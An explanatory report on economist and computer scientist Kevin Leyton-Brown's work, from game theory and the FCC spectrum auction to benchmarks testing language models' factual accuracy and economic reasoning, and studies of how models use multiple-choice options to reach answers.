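# Kevin Leyton-Brown on testing language models and on AI's effects on society

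## From game theory to language models: his work before 2024

Kevin Leyton-Brown is a professor of computer science at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. He works mostly on problems that involve both AI and economics. He has helped design electronic markets, used game theory to study strategic behaviour, and built algorithms for problems too large to solve by checking every possibility. Around 2023 he began publishing on language models, AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt.

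He entered McMaster University intending to study philosophy, switched to computer science and kept philosophy as a minor. According to UBC alumni magazine's *Can AI change life for the better?*, at Stanford he studied under the computer scientist Yoav Shoham and collaborated with the Nobel-winning economist Paul Milgrom. He finished his doctorate there in 2003, according to UBC Computer Science's *Biography*. He now holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, part of a national programme of research chairs, at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). At UBC he directs the Centre for AI Decision-making and Action, which brings together more than 100 professors from 27 departments, schools and institutes. In May 2026 he won the ACM-AAAI Allen Newell Award, a joint prize of two professional societies for computing and AI, "for fundamental contributions to artificial intelligence and machine learning".

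He also advises OneChronos, AnyLog, AI21 Labs and the auction consultancy Auctionomics, and he co-founded Meta-Algorithmic Technologies and Kudu, a crop market in Uganda. The AI21 role is the most relevant to this report, because AI21 develops language models and he wrote his first papers on them with its researchers.

### Games, equilibria and the "twins"

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Suppose two maize sellers in the same market each set a high or low price without knowing what the other will do. In each cell below, the first number is seller A's utility and the second is seller B's.

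| | B sets a high price | B sets a low price |
|---|---|---|
| A sets a high price | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A sets a low price | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Utility is a number measuring how much someone values an outcome. A player's best response is the choice that gives them the most utility against a particular choice by the other player. A's best response is a low price whether B sets a high price, in which case A gets 4 instead of 3, or a low one, in which case A gets 2 instead of 1. The high price is therefore a dominated strategy, meaning another strategy does better whatever the opponent does.

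A does not need a good guess about B to choose between the two prices. Let p be the probability that B sets a high price. A's expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p from a high price and 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p from a low one. The low price gives A exactly 1 more for every value of p.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which everyone is playing a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. Here the only equilibrium is for both sellers to set low prices. Each gets 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both set high prices. Dominance does not always determine the outcome. If undercutting a rival paid 2 instead of 4, each seller's best response would be to match the other's price. Neither strategy would be dominated, both matching pairs would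 be equilibria, and each seller would have to form a view about what the other would do.

If twenty sellers each choose between two prices, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible outcomes, and a full table of each seller's utility in every outcome would hold about 21 million entries. Much of Leyton-Brown's earlier research was about making such games small enough for a computer to handle. *Kevin Leyton-Brown*, a profile by Canada's computer science association, CS-Can/Info-Can, credits him with the first representation language for large, general settings in which all players interact.

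In Amii's *AI and Economics*, a podcast recorded at an Edmonton conference and released in June 2026, he explained his career between the two fields by calling them "two twins separated at birth", with different upbringings and "exactly the same genetic code". Both model how a decision-maker with some utility function should act under uncertainty. Economists have traditionally studied how large groups make decisions, while AI researchers have concentrated on building single agents. Systems of many interacting AI agents blur that distinction, and he thinks lessons from economics will help people build them well.

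The two fields differ in emphasis. Economists have a long-standing theory of individual choice, and AI researchers were studying groups of agents well before language models. Leyton-Brown's home page, *Kevin Leyton-Brown*, lists *Multiagent Systems*, a textbook he wrote with Shoham. But the fields do share a core, so if an AI agent is supposed to choose as economic theory prescribes, an economics exam is a fair test of it. He and his co-authors built on this idea in STEER, a set of tests they began to publish in 2024.

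### Two markets

His largest market project was an auction of broadcast spectrum by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Governments had given most of the spectrum to radio and television stations decades earlier, largely for free. Mobile phone companies later wanted the low frequencies in particular, because signals at those frequencies pass through concrete. Many television stations hardly used their spectrum any more, since most of their viewers had moved to cable, but they would not give it up without payment. The FCC therefore planned to buy broadcasting rights from some of the roughly 2,000 stations, move the remaining stations into a narrower band, and sell the cleared frequencies to mobile operators.

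On the buying side, the FCC made each station an offer and lowered the offers round by round. A station that turned down a reduced offer stayed on the air and needed a channel in the narrower band. So before each reduction, the auction software had to confirm that the station could still fit alongside all the others that were staying.

That check is hard because two stations whose signals overlap cannot share a channel. Three stations that all overlap simply need three channels, but the number of possible assignments grows quickly with more stations. With 5 channels, 10 stations have nearly 10 million possible assignments and 20 stations have about 95 trillion. The task is a form of graph colouring, and no known method solves every large case quickly. The practical approach is to write it as a satisfiability problem, which means checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true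 at once, and to use software tuned to the cases that come up. Leyton-Brown had worked on this for years and helped to create SATzilla, a portfolio of satisfiability algorithms. Speed was worth money in the auction because, when the software could not find an assignment in time, the FCC could not safely lower its offer and risked paying the station more than it had to.

The auction netted the American and Canadian governments more than $7 billion. The UBC alumni magazine writes that Leyton-Brown designed the AI algorithm for it, which gives him rather too much credit. In *Kevin Canadian Association Award*, Auctionomics describes him as a core member of its team on the auction.

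Kudu was a much smaller project. Leyton-Brown spent part of a sabbatical at Makerere University in Kampala, from September 2010 to January 2011, and noticed that subsistence farmers, especially in rural areas, were failing to sell their crops or accepting terrible prices while buyers elsewhere overpaid or went without. He worked with a local partner to develop a mobile app that matched farmers with buyers. Users also valued having a benchmark price that everyone could see, and he said that "people needed good price data more than they needed matchmaking."

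Game theory gives a plausible reason. A farmer who does not know the price of maize in town cannot tell a poor offer from a fair one, so accepting a poor offer may be the best response to what the farmer knows. Publishing the price changes this, even if the farmer keeps selling to the same trader. The magazine adds that better information benefits both sides. That seems likely where a sale would otherwise have fallen through, but less likely for a trader who had been profiting from the farmer's ignorance.

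### The 2016 AI100 report

Between these projects he took part in an early attempt to forecast AI's effects on society. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, convenes a panel of experts every five years. Leyton-Brown was on the first panel, which had seventeen members under Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), covered only a typical North American city and eight areas of life, including transport, healthcare and work, and left out military uses.

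The panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own and nobody was likely to soon. It thought superhuman robots were not on the horizon and were probably not even possible. It worried more that fear and suspicion would slow AI down or drive it underground, which would hinder work on making it safe. These judgements rested on a view of AI as a collection of narrow tools, each the product of years of specialised research, with no "general purpose" AI in sight. That view has not lasted. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes the chair of the November 2026 panel calling powerful general-purpose tools "an everyday reality", and Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists among that panel's main findings that risks "once seen as pure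 science fiction are now emerging".

The chapter on jobs has held up better, partly because its predictions were more cautious. In AI100's *Employment and Workplace*, the panel expected AI to replace tasks before whole jobs, and to do so gradually, affecting people as different as radiologists, truck drivers and gardeners. It thought AI was "highly unlikely" to replace all human jobs within a single generation. But it also thought that, in the long run, most citizens' labour might no longer pay for an acceptable standard of living, and that without new policies a small group at the top might take most of the gains. It called for a political response, and mentioned better public services for everyone or a guaranteed basic income. All seventeen members signed the text, so it is impossible to say how much of this came from Leyton-Brown. He has returned to jobs and the distribution of wealth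 under his own name since 2024.

### The papers with AI21

Leyton-Brown moved into language models through AI21, which his former supervisor, Shoham, co-founded. He and Shoham co-authored two papers in 2023. The main one is *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023). Leyton-Brown is the eighth of its ten authors, all of whom listed AI21 as their affiliation.

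The paper addressed a flaw in how researchers measured the factual accuracy of language models. They usually let a model write freely and then checked its claims. But a model writing freely mostly covers common things, so rare facts hardly affect the score. Muhlgay and colleagues wanted to choose which facts to test. Their method, FACTOR, turns any body of reliable text into a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for scoring and comparing models.

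The procedure takes one sentence of at least ten words from each document and keeps all the text before it as context. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, then writes false versions of the sentence, first noting the change it will make and then making it, which keeps the edits small. There are five kinds of error. One of the paper's examples is a sentence about a man named Donne who, after completing his term in one office, became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. A false version may

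- give him a different office (an entity error),
- have him decline the post (predicate),
- move the date to 1987 (circumstance),
- turn "he" into "she" (coreference), or
- put the appointment before the end of his term instead of after it (link).

A second model then estimates the probability that each new sentence contradicts the original, and the procedure keeps only those that score above 0.6, or above 0.3 for coreference errors. A third model, the small version of GPT-2, screens out clumsily worded sentences so that a tested model cannot identify the false sentence by its style. The procedure keeps three false versions of each true sentence, with different kinds of error where possible.

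The scoring involves no question and no written answer. For a context t and a candidate sentence c, the researchers compute

log p(c | t) / |c|

where p(c | t) is the probability that the model gives to the sentence after that context, and |c| is the sentence's length in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Dividing by length stops short sentences from winning merely by being short. The model passes an item if the true sentence gets the highest value of the four, so random choice would score 25%. The paper describes this as a multi-choice task, but the model never sees the four sentences side by side. It cannot compare them or work by elimination, as it could in the multiple-choice tests that Leyton-Brown later came to criticise.

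Muhlgay and colleagues built three benchmarks, one each from Wikipedia (2,994 items), Reuters news (1,036) and answers to specialists' questions (236). They chose texts that none of the tested models had trained on, to avoid data contamination, which inflates a model's scores when it has already seen the test material. They checked samples by hand and found that more than 97% of the supposedly false versions were false. But between 13% and 16% contradicted themselves, for example by saying that a couple married in 2010 and divorced in 2009, so a model could reject those without knowing any facts.

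The tested models were GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, open models with up to 66 billion parameters that are long since obsolete. Larger models generally did better, but the best scores were only 58.0% on Wikipedia, 68.1% on news and 55.9% on the specialist answers. Scores rose consistently when the models could draw on retrieved documents. The retrieval method came from the other 2023 paper, *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, by Ram, Levine and colleagues, again including Leyton-Brown and Shoham. It leaves the model unchanged. In the FACTOR tests, a search engine ran every 8 tokens, using the last 32 tokens as its query, and the software put the document it found in front of the model's input.

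FACTOR scores mostly agreed with perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text (lower is better), which researchers often used as a stand-in for factual knowledge. But GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had slightly better perplexity on Wikipedia than OPT-66B, 7.4 against 7.6, yet scored 53.5% on FACTOR against OPT-66B's 57.7%. To see which measure was more reliable, the researchers had both models continue passages from just before the fact being tested and judged the results by hand. Among continuations that addressed the fact, 38.8% of OPT-66B's were true and 24.8% of GPT-J's, consistent with their FACTOR scores. OPT-66B's figure was 46.6% on items it had got right in FACTOR and 4.6% on those it had got wrong.

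This is decent evidence that the score tracks what a model will write, but it comes from one pair of models and only from Wikipedia. More than half of the continuations were excluded because they never reached the fact in question. Muhlgay and colleagues warned that prompts written for Wikipedia might work less well in more specialised fields, and that anyone using a language model in a sensitive setting would still need people to check it.

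## Testing whether language models reason soundly about economics, 2024 to 2025

By 2023 developers were building "agents" in which a language model made decisions, for example about someone's finances or the next move in a game. In *STEER*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2024) argued that people need a way to test such a system's economic rationality before trusting it to decide for them. By economic rationality they meant making choices that maximise expected utility, given consistent preferences and beliefs. Leyton-Brown is the fifth of the paper's six authors.

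Raman and colleagues limited their exam to questions with clear answers, which economic theory does not always provide, for example when a game has two equilibria. In ambiguous cases they specified the behaviour they wanted, for instance by asking for a Nash equilibrium, or used special cases, such as avoiding dominated strategies. They also drew on psychology experiments on common mistakes, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with a bad project because of the money already spent on it.

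### How STEER works

The researchers divided economic rationality into 64 elements, each a skill that they could test separately, and grouped them into four settings. The first, "Foundations", covers arithmetic, optimisation, probability, logic and reasoning about what others believe. The second covers decisions that one person makes alone, and the third covers strategic settings, the subject of game theory. The fourth covers decisions on behalf of a group, such as combining many people's preferences into one choice.

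The researchers created multiple-choice questions for 49 of the elements, 500 for each, or 24,500 in all. For each element they wrote several templates by hand, each with instructions and an example question, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo produced variations. One template describes a half-built factory whose expected value has fallen and asks whether to finish or abandon it. If finishing would cost another $3 million and the factory would then be worth $2 million, the right answer is to abandon it, no matter how much the company has already spent.

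Software removed badly formatted questions, and two people checked a tenth of the rest, judging 98.54% of those valid. GPT-4 Turbo helped write the questions and was later tested on them, which might have given it an advantage.

The templates vary in domain, such as medicine or finance, and in difficulty, on a scale of school grades up to 13. Raman and colleagues admitted that the grades were somewhat arbitrary. They also drew a graph showing which elements depend on which. For example, to simplify a game by repeatedly removing dominated strategies, a player must read a table of payoffs, work out what others believe, find a best response and spot a dominated strategy. Spotting a dominated strategy requires ranking payoffs consistently. The graph helps to locate the cause when a model fails at the advanced skill, and a model that passes while failing at the simpler skills may fail when the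 question is reworded.

The results go into a "report card" scored by a rubric the user sets. Someone building a medical adviser can count only medical questions about individual decisions, and a social scientist who wants a model to stand in for human subjects can give it higher marks for making the mistakes people make.

### The first 14 models

Guessing works better with two options than with four, so the researchers also reported normalized accuracy, which corrects for it. The STEER paper defines this as accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing, divided by the accuracy of guessing, and gives its range as −1 to 1. That cannot be right for a four-option question, on which a perfect model would score (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = 3. The appendix to STEER-ME, the follow-up test, has a definition that works. A model gains 1 point for each right answer and loses 1/(n − 1) for each wrong one, where n is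 the number of options. If a is the share of questions it gets right, its average score is

a − (1 − a)/(n − 1) = (a − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n)

The score measures how far a model gets from guessing (0) towards perfect accuracy (1). With four options, a model that gets half the questions right scores one third. The STEER paper describes GPT-4 Turbo's overall score of 0.3302 as closing a third of that gap, which fits this definition.

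GPT-4 Turbo came first, with 63.61% of answers correct. Raman and colleagues called its performance excellent up to grade 5 (dominant strategies), decent up to grade 7 (not overvaluing something just because one owns it) and no better than guessing from grade 9 (best response). "Excellent" is generous, since they report that the model closed three quarters of the gap on the foundations but only about half by grades 3 and 4. On best response it scored −0.121, slightly worse than guessing, even though each question fixes the opponent's action.

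Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat guessing. The smallest Llama-2 model got only 9.06% right, which is worse than guessing, so ignorance of economics can hardly be the whole explanation. STEER-ME suggests that models also lose marks on format, because they sometimes give their highest probability to a token that is not one of the option letters.

The overall averages also call for some caution. Llama-2 70b was 22 percentage points behind GPT-4 Turbo on plain accuracy but only 0.04 behind on normalized accuracy. Both definitions of normalized accuracy enlarge differences in accuracy, so the gap should have grown unless Llama-2 70b was well ahead on many elements. But the paper reports that GPT-4 Turbo won nearly all the head-to-head comparisons.

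Asking the models to explain their reasoning improved their scores, sometimes by a lot. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.079 to 0.508 on avoiding the certainty effect, in which people's attitude to risk changes inconsistently when one option is a sure thing. Raman and colleagues therefore described the scores as lower bounds on what the models could do. They had no human scores for comparison.

The dependency graph also exposed a fault in the exam. Models did better at finding Nash equilibria than at removing dominated strategies, which was supposed to be a prerequisite. The researchers concluded that their equilibrium questions included too few games that can be solved by removing dominated strategies. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), a paper from an outside group, took economics problems from STEER but called its game theory questions "noisier" and added games from another collection.

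### One standard of rationality among several

STEER's correct answers follow the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which require consistent preferences but allow a person to dislike risk. Where the axioms allow more than one answer, STEER adds the much more contestable standard of risk neutrality, which means valuing a gamble at its average payout.

In one sample question, one job pays $82,500 and another pays $75,000 with a 50% chance of a $20,000 bonus. The second pays $85,000 on average, but someone with little in the bank could sensibly take the first, so the question specifies that the goal is to maximise expected salary. Another sample question, about what a company should do, doesn't specify a goal. Drug X has a 35% chance of saving 1,500 patients and a 65% chance of making 500 worse, while drug Y has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 and a 50% chance of making 1,000 worse.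 If each patient made worse cancels out one saved, X averages a gain of 200 patients and Y averages zero. But a company that cared only about the chance of success would choose Y.

Raman and colleagues anticipated the objection. They did not claim that their answers were right in every circumstance, and said they had chosen them as an easily understood reference point. This is a reasonable defence, and the adjustable rubric helps, but choosing which elements count does not show how well a model would serve a cautious investor. The objection also does not apply to much of the test. Playing a dominated strategy is a mistake whatever one's attitude to risk, and the certainty-effect questions check only whether choices are consistent.

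Other researchers have used tests without a single right answer. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks with conflicting objectives and measured how they traded one off against another, and how reliably. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favoured equal splits when dividing money in simple games, and estimated that the models were more averse to inequality than people in similar experiments. Equal splits are rational for someone who values fairness, but the models' choices moved towards larger payoffs when the researchers reframed the task, for example by hiding its social context. An exam like STEER could miss this problem, because a model may know which choice maximises a payoff and still choose differently when acting as an agent.

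### STEER-ME and near-miss answers

STEER left out much of ordinary economics, including non-strategic settings, where each participant is too small to move prices. A small farm deciding between wheat and corn, for example, takes market prices as given, whereas a phone manufacturer setting a price has to think about its rivals. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS conference, extended the method to non-strategic settings with 58 new elements, which range from basic calculus to the decisions of consumers and firms, market prices and the effects of taxes. Leyton-Brown was again one of several authors, all from UBC. They had questions ready for only some of the elements, and the preprint gives the number as 30, 35 and 37 in different places.

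The new test came with auto-STEER, a procedure for generating new questions. The researchers wrote question templates by hand, with blanks for the numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each template for new domains, and people checked and corrected every result. GPT-4o then changed the perspective, for example from "you" to "she", and varied the wording and objects. The researchers spot-checked 500 templates per element and judged 99.88% valid. A program then filled in random but sensible numbers and calculated the correct answer. Using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o to write the questions made no difference to the models' scores, which eases the concern that a model might have an advantage on questions it helped write.

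Fresh questions should reduce data contamination, since a model cannot have memorised numbers that did not exist when it was trained. But a developer can still train a model on thousands of questions of the same kind. The preprint's claim that auto-STEER mitigates contamination became the more cautious "could help to reduce the risk" in the published abstract.

The best of the 27 models was o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps before every answer. It came first on all 13 elements Raman and colleagues tested it on, including some where every other model scored close to chance. Cost and time limited how many elements they could test, to 35 for the other commercial models and 20 for the open ones.

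The researchers called some mistakes "near-miss" answers, meaning correct solutions to a slightly different problem. Economists use two kinds of demand function. Marshallian demand is what a person buys to get the most utility from a fixed budget. Hicksian demand is what a person buys to reach a fixed level of utility as cheaply as possible.

Suppose a shopper's utility is the quantity of coffee multiplied by the quantity of bread. Coffee costs $4 a unit, bread costs $1 and the budget is $40. The shopper does best to buy 5 units of coffee and 20 of bread, for a utility of 100. This is also the cheapest way to reach a utility of 100, so Marshallian and Hicksian demand are the same. If the price of coffee rises to $16, the shopper can afford a utility of only 25 with the same $40 and buys 1.25 units of coffee, which is the Marshallian demand. The cheapest way to keep utility at 100 is to buy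 2.5 units of coffee and 40 of bread for $80, so the Hicksian demand for coffee is 2.5.

When a question asked for Hicksian demand, models often calculated Marshallian demand, the more familiar of the two. This mistake accounted for 51.2% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 48.9% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but only 23.4% and 15.2% for the smaller GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Raman and colleagues could detect the confusion only when the model got the Marshallian answer right, so weaker models may have made the same mistake but also miscalculated the Marshallian answer.

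Another near-miss appeared in questions about spreading consumption over time, where 36.2% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers discounted two years of future income as if it would all arrive after one year. Such answers are worrying because a user who needs the model's help is unlikely to notice that it has solved the wrong problem.

### The wallet-maker's question

The answer options could also help a model reach an answer. In one STEER-ME question, John's company makes leather wallets, producing 3.97K^0.45 units with capital K. John has capital of 3.3, and tomorrow the price will be 2.7 with probability 0.24, 2.14 with probability 0.42 or 3.52 with probability 0.34. Raising his capital to K2 costs (K2 − 3.3)², and he multiplies future revenue by a discount factor of 0.37. The model must work out how much capital he should add for tomorrow to maximise his profits.

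The expected price is

0.24 × 2.7 + 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.34 × 3.52 = 2.7436

so, if John cares only about the average result, he should maximise

0.37 × 2.7436 × 3.97 × K2^0.45 − (K2 − 3.3)²

At the best K2, a little more capital adds as much discounted revenue as it adds cost. Taking the derivative gives

1.8135 × K2^(−0.55) = 2(K2 − 3.3)

The solution is about K2 = 3.74, so John should add 0.44.

GPT-4o got the right answer without solving this equation. It put each of the four options into the profit formula and chose the one that gave the highest profit. The profits are as follows.

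| Extra capital | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| 0.44 | 7.10 |
| 0.14 | 7.01 |
| 1.1 | 6.64 |
| 0.09 | 6.97 |

The researchers spot-checked correct answers to profit-maximisation questions from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all of them used this shortcut. A model still has to build the right profit formula before it can compare the options, so it isn't guessing blindly. But the shortcut skips the step that the question was meant to test, and it wouldn't help a real wallet-maker, who isn't given four candidate investments that include the best one.

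Raman and colleagues tested how much the models relied on the list of answer options. When GPT-4o had to write its chain of thought, the intermediate steps before its final answer, without seeing the options, its accuracy on profit maximisation fell from 33.2% to 27.1%. Guessing would score 25%. They also replaced one listed answer, sometimes the correct one, with "none of the above". When this replaced the correct answer, accuracy fell by 20.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15.1% for o1-preview and 11.2% for GPT-4o. In the free-text format, which gives no options, no model they tested passed 10%. They did not test o1-preview this way.

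These figures probably understate the models' grasp of economics. John's equation has no simple algebraic solution, so a model has to approximate the answer by trial and error, and the free-text scoring accepted only answers within about 2% of the correct value. A model could set up the problem correctly and still fail on arithmetic. The researchers found that models that were relatively good with exponents lost less accuracy on economics questions that used them (a correlation of 0.774).

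A simpler task provides better evidence that the multiple-choice options gave models hints. When models had to add up the demand of many identical consumers, they often failed to multiply by the number of consumers if they could not see the options, but did multiply if they could. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 38% when the correct answer had five digits to 72% when it had six, presumably because seeing large numbers among the options made it more likely to multiply. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown later measured how much models gain from seeing the options across 15 benchmarks in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025).

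### Later tests, 2025 and 2026

In Amii's June 2026 podcast, Leyton-Brown asked, "What happens when you give an economics final to ChatGPT?" His papers suggest that in 2024 and 2025 the result depended heavily on the model and on whether the exam was multiple choice. The result also depends on what the exam covers. STEER and STEER-ME test theory, while *EconCausal* (2025) tests whether a model can predict the direction of an effect that economists have observed in a particular place, period or market.

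The models he tested are now old, but some newer ones still make mistakes on STEER-ME. *QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) presents a tool that searches a benchmark for question templates a model reliably gets wrong. The tool keeps a range of plausible error rates for each template and mostly tests those that look hardest, with new numbers in each question. Once the low end of a template's range passes a chosen threshold, the tool can certify the template as hard and move on. This guards against mistaking a few unlucky failures for a real weakness.

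They ran it on GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model from March 2026, with a budget of 20,000 questions. Numerical problems about smoothing consumption over time made up most of the hardest part of STEER-ME, with error rates near the 75% that guessing would produce. These were the problems on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had mishandled two years of income. The result shows a persistent weakness in a small model but is little evidence about the strongest ones.

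*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), by an economist at the State University of New York at Albany, tested 38 models on something close to an economics final exam. It used 60 graduate microeconomics problems, kept private to keep them out of training data, and another model marked the answers against worked solutions. The models averaged 58.7%, and the best reached 83.4%. The scores are not directly comparable with STEER-ME's because the problems differ, but a model that solves five in six graduate problems is plainly well beyond those that could not score above 10% on free-text profit maximisation questions. The average also understates what the models could do, because Akimitsu left the reasoning mode off in the 16 models where it was off by default.

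Akimitsu then added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to each problem. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points. Models that reasoned by default scored higher than those with no reasoning mode, but Akimitsu found no clear difference in how much accuracy the two groups lost. The answers followed from the written reasoning almost as often as before (84.6% of the time, down from 85.9%), so a reader who checked only for that consistency would have missed most of the new mistakes.

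## What multiple-choice scores measure, 2025 to 2026

GPT-4o had answered the wallet-maker's question by trying out the listed options, which left open how common such shortcuts were outside economics. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown looked for them across 15 benchmarks and 27 models in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, released in July 2025 and revised that October. ICML, a major machine learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

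The multiple-choice format is popular because a program can grade it, and for years the scores tracked other measures of ability reasonably well. But people rarely ask language models multiple-choice questions. The paper cites a count in which they made up 7.2% of the requests in a set of shared ChatGPT conversations, compared with 66% of the tasks in Meta's announcement of its Llama 3.1 models.

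### Four ways to ask the same question

The benchmarks included school arithmetic, competition mathematics, STEER-ME, the 57 subjects of MMLU and the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. The researchers kept each question and its correct answer fixed and changed only what they showed the model and when.

- In the free-text format, the model saw only the question, wrote its chain of thought and gave an answer.
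- With options first, it saw the question and the options together and could reason about both before picking one.
- With options last, it answered from the question alone, then saw the options and picked the one that best matched its answer. Some models had to pick at once, while most reasoning models could reason again.
- With options only, it never saw the question.

To measure exploitation, the researchers compared the options-first score with what the model's knowledge and some guessing would produce. Let k be the number of options, A_MC the accuracy with options first and A_FT the accuracy in free text. A model that guessed at random on every question it could not answer in free text would score

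A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k = A_FT × (k − 1)/k + 1/k

Exploitation, E, is whatever the model scores above that:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

If a model scores 90% with four options and 60% in free text, guessing on the other 40% of questions would add 10 points to the free-text score. Knowledge and guessing therefore explain a score of 0.70, and E is the remaining 0.20.

Even with a perfect multiple-choice score, a model's E cannot exceed (1 − A_FT) × (k − 1)/k. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.34% in free text, so with four options its E could not exceed about 0.17, however much it relied on them. This limit partly explains why the three reasoning models with the highest E all had fewer than 14 billion parameters. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options first, so those with the lowest free-text scores had the most room to gain.

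E also counts partial knowledge as exploitation. If the model in the example knew enough to rule out two wrong options on each question it failed in free text, it would guess right on half of those questions and score 0.80 without exploitation. The formula would still count 0.10 of that score as exploitation.

### What the options gave away

All the models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher with options first than in free text, and the difference was larger for reasoning models. The first version of the paper put the difference at 20 to 30 points. These figures are not adjusted for guessing, which alone would add 12.5 points for a model that scored 50% in free text. After the researchers adjusted for guessing, nearly every model still did better with options first.

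One innocent explanation is that a model works out a slightly wrong answer and picks the nearest option. The researchers checked this on questions that a model got right with options and wrong without them. It explained only about 23% of these cases for reasoning models, but 86% for Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model without reasoning training.

Some models beat chance without seeing the question. Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, did so by 13 points, and every reasoning model tested scored higher than every non-reasoning model. A few non-reasoning models scored below chance because they followed cues that pointed to wrong answers.

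The none-of-the-above option removed some of this advantage. With four options, it replaced the correct answer in a quarter of the questions and a random wrong answer in the rest, so a model that always chose it would do no better than guessing. With the question hidden, adding this option cut the reasoning models' lead over the others from 12.63 points to 5.29. Most models lost 2 to 15 points of accuracy when they first answered from the question, then reasoned again over the altered options.

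Part of that lost lead came from a new mistake. With the question hidden, reasoning models chose "none of the above" 55.82% of the time, apparently because they treated the item as a trick. They chose it more selectively when they had worked on the question first. DeepSeek R1 70B was right 85% of the times it chose "none of the above", though it chose it in only 58% of the cases where it should have. The researchers wrote that most reasoning models followed this pattern, but the results in their table are more mixed. QwQ 32B was right only 21% of the times it chose "none of the above", no better than chance.

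Harder wrong answers did not reliably help either. MMLU-Pro expands MMLU's four options to ten, but on a scale that corrects for guessing, reasoning models gained more from its options alone than non-reasoning models gained from MMLU's. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found a stronger effect when they trained a small model to pick answers without seeing the questions. The model scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong answers in MMLU-Pro, and the researchers suspect that machine-written options are easier to tell from correct ones.

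### How much of the gap comes from grading

The UBC researchers graded free-text answers strictly. Their program rounded the correct answer to as many decimal places as the model had given and required an exact match. If the correct answer was 3.1416, a model could pass with 3.14 but would fail with 3.1417. The published code also handles algebraic expressions but has no step for recognising a correct answer that is worded differently.

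Many questions also make little sense without their options. The researchers removed those containing phrases such as "which of the following", cutting MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. They also dropped questions from the free-text comparison when their program could not grade the answers. But a phrase search cannot show that a question has only one reasonable answer. When Chandak and colleagues had people check for this, they discarded more than half of their questions. Both problems lower free-text scores and so inflate E.

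In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) found that the effect can be very large for questions about videos. On the EgoSchema benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% with options but only 22.6% when a Claude model graded its free-text answers against the correct one. When another model instead matched the free-text answers to the nearest option, the score was 73.9%. Matching is a little generous, because a vague answer can still be closer to the correct option than to the others, but the result suggests that most of the 58-point gap came from the grading. On another benchmark, LVBench, the same three scores were 84.1%, 63.8% and 67.7%, so most of the gap remained after matching.

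Piercy and colleagues also tested AI agents that search a video over many steps, showing them the answer options only at the final step. Across three agents and six benchmarks, scores were within 3.4 points of what they were when the agents saw the options from the start. Seeing the options early evidently did little to guide the search, but the agents could still have used them to eliminate answers at the end.

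Wording cannot explain the gap when the answers are numbers. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on the same problems either with options or with instructions to write a program that computed the answer. After the researchers removed questions with faulty answer keys and corrected for guessing, the models still scored 12 to 27 points higher with options. For models that are poor at coding, some of that difference comes from having to write a program. Together, the later studies suggest that the advantage is real but smaller than the UBC team's 30 to 40 points.

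### Whether using the options takes skill

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, disputed many researchers' assumption that a model which succeeds without the question must be using a superficial trick. They ran 12 models on three benchmarks, with and without reasoning. All the models beat chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning improved the options-only score in 15 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs, compared with 25 or 27 (the paper gives both figures) when the question was visible.

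They then read 180 chains of thought that models had written for ARC without seeing the questions. In some, the models relied on shallow cues, for example picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. Their guesses at the question matched the original 83% of the time when they went on to pick the correct answer, and 9% of the time when they picked a wrong one. A written chain of thought may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues treated these findings as "soft evidence".

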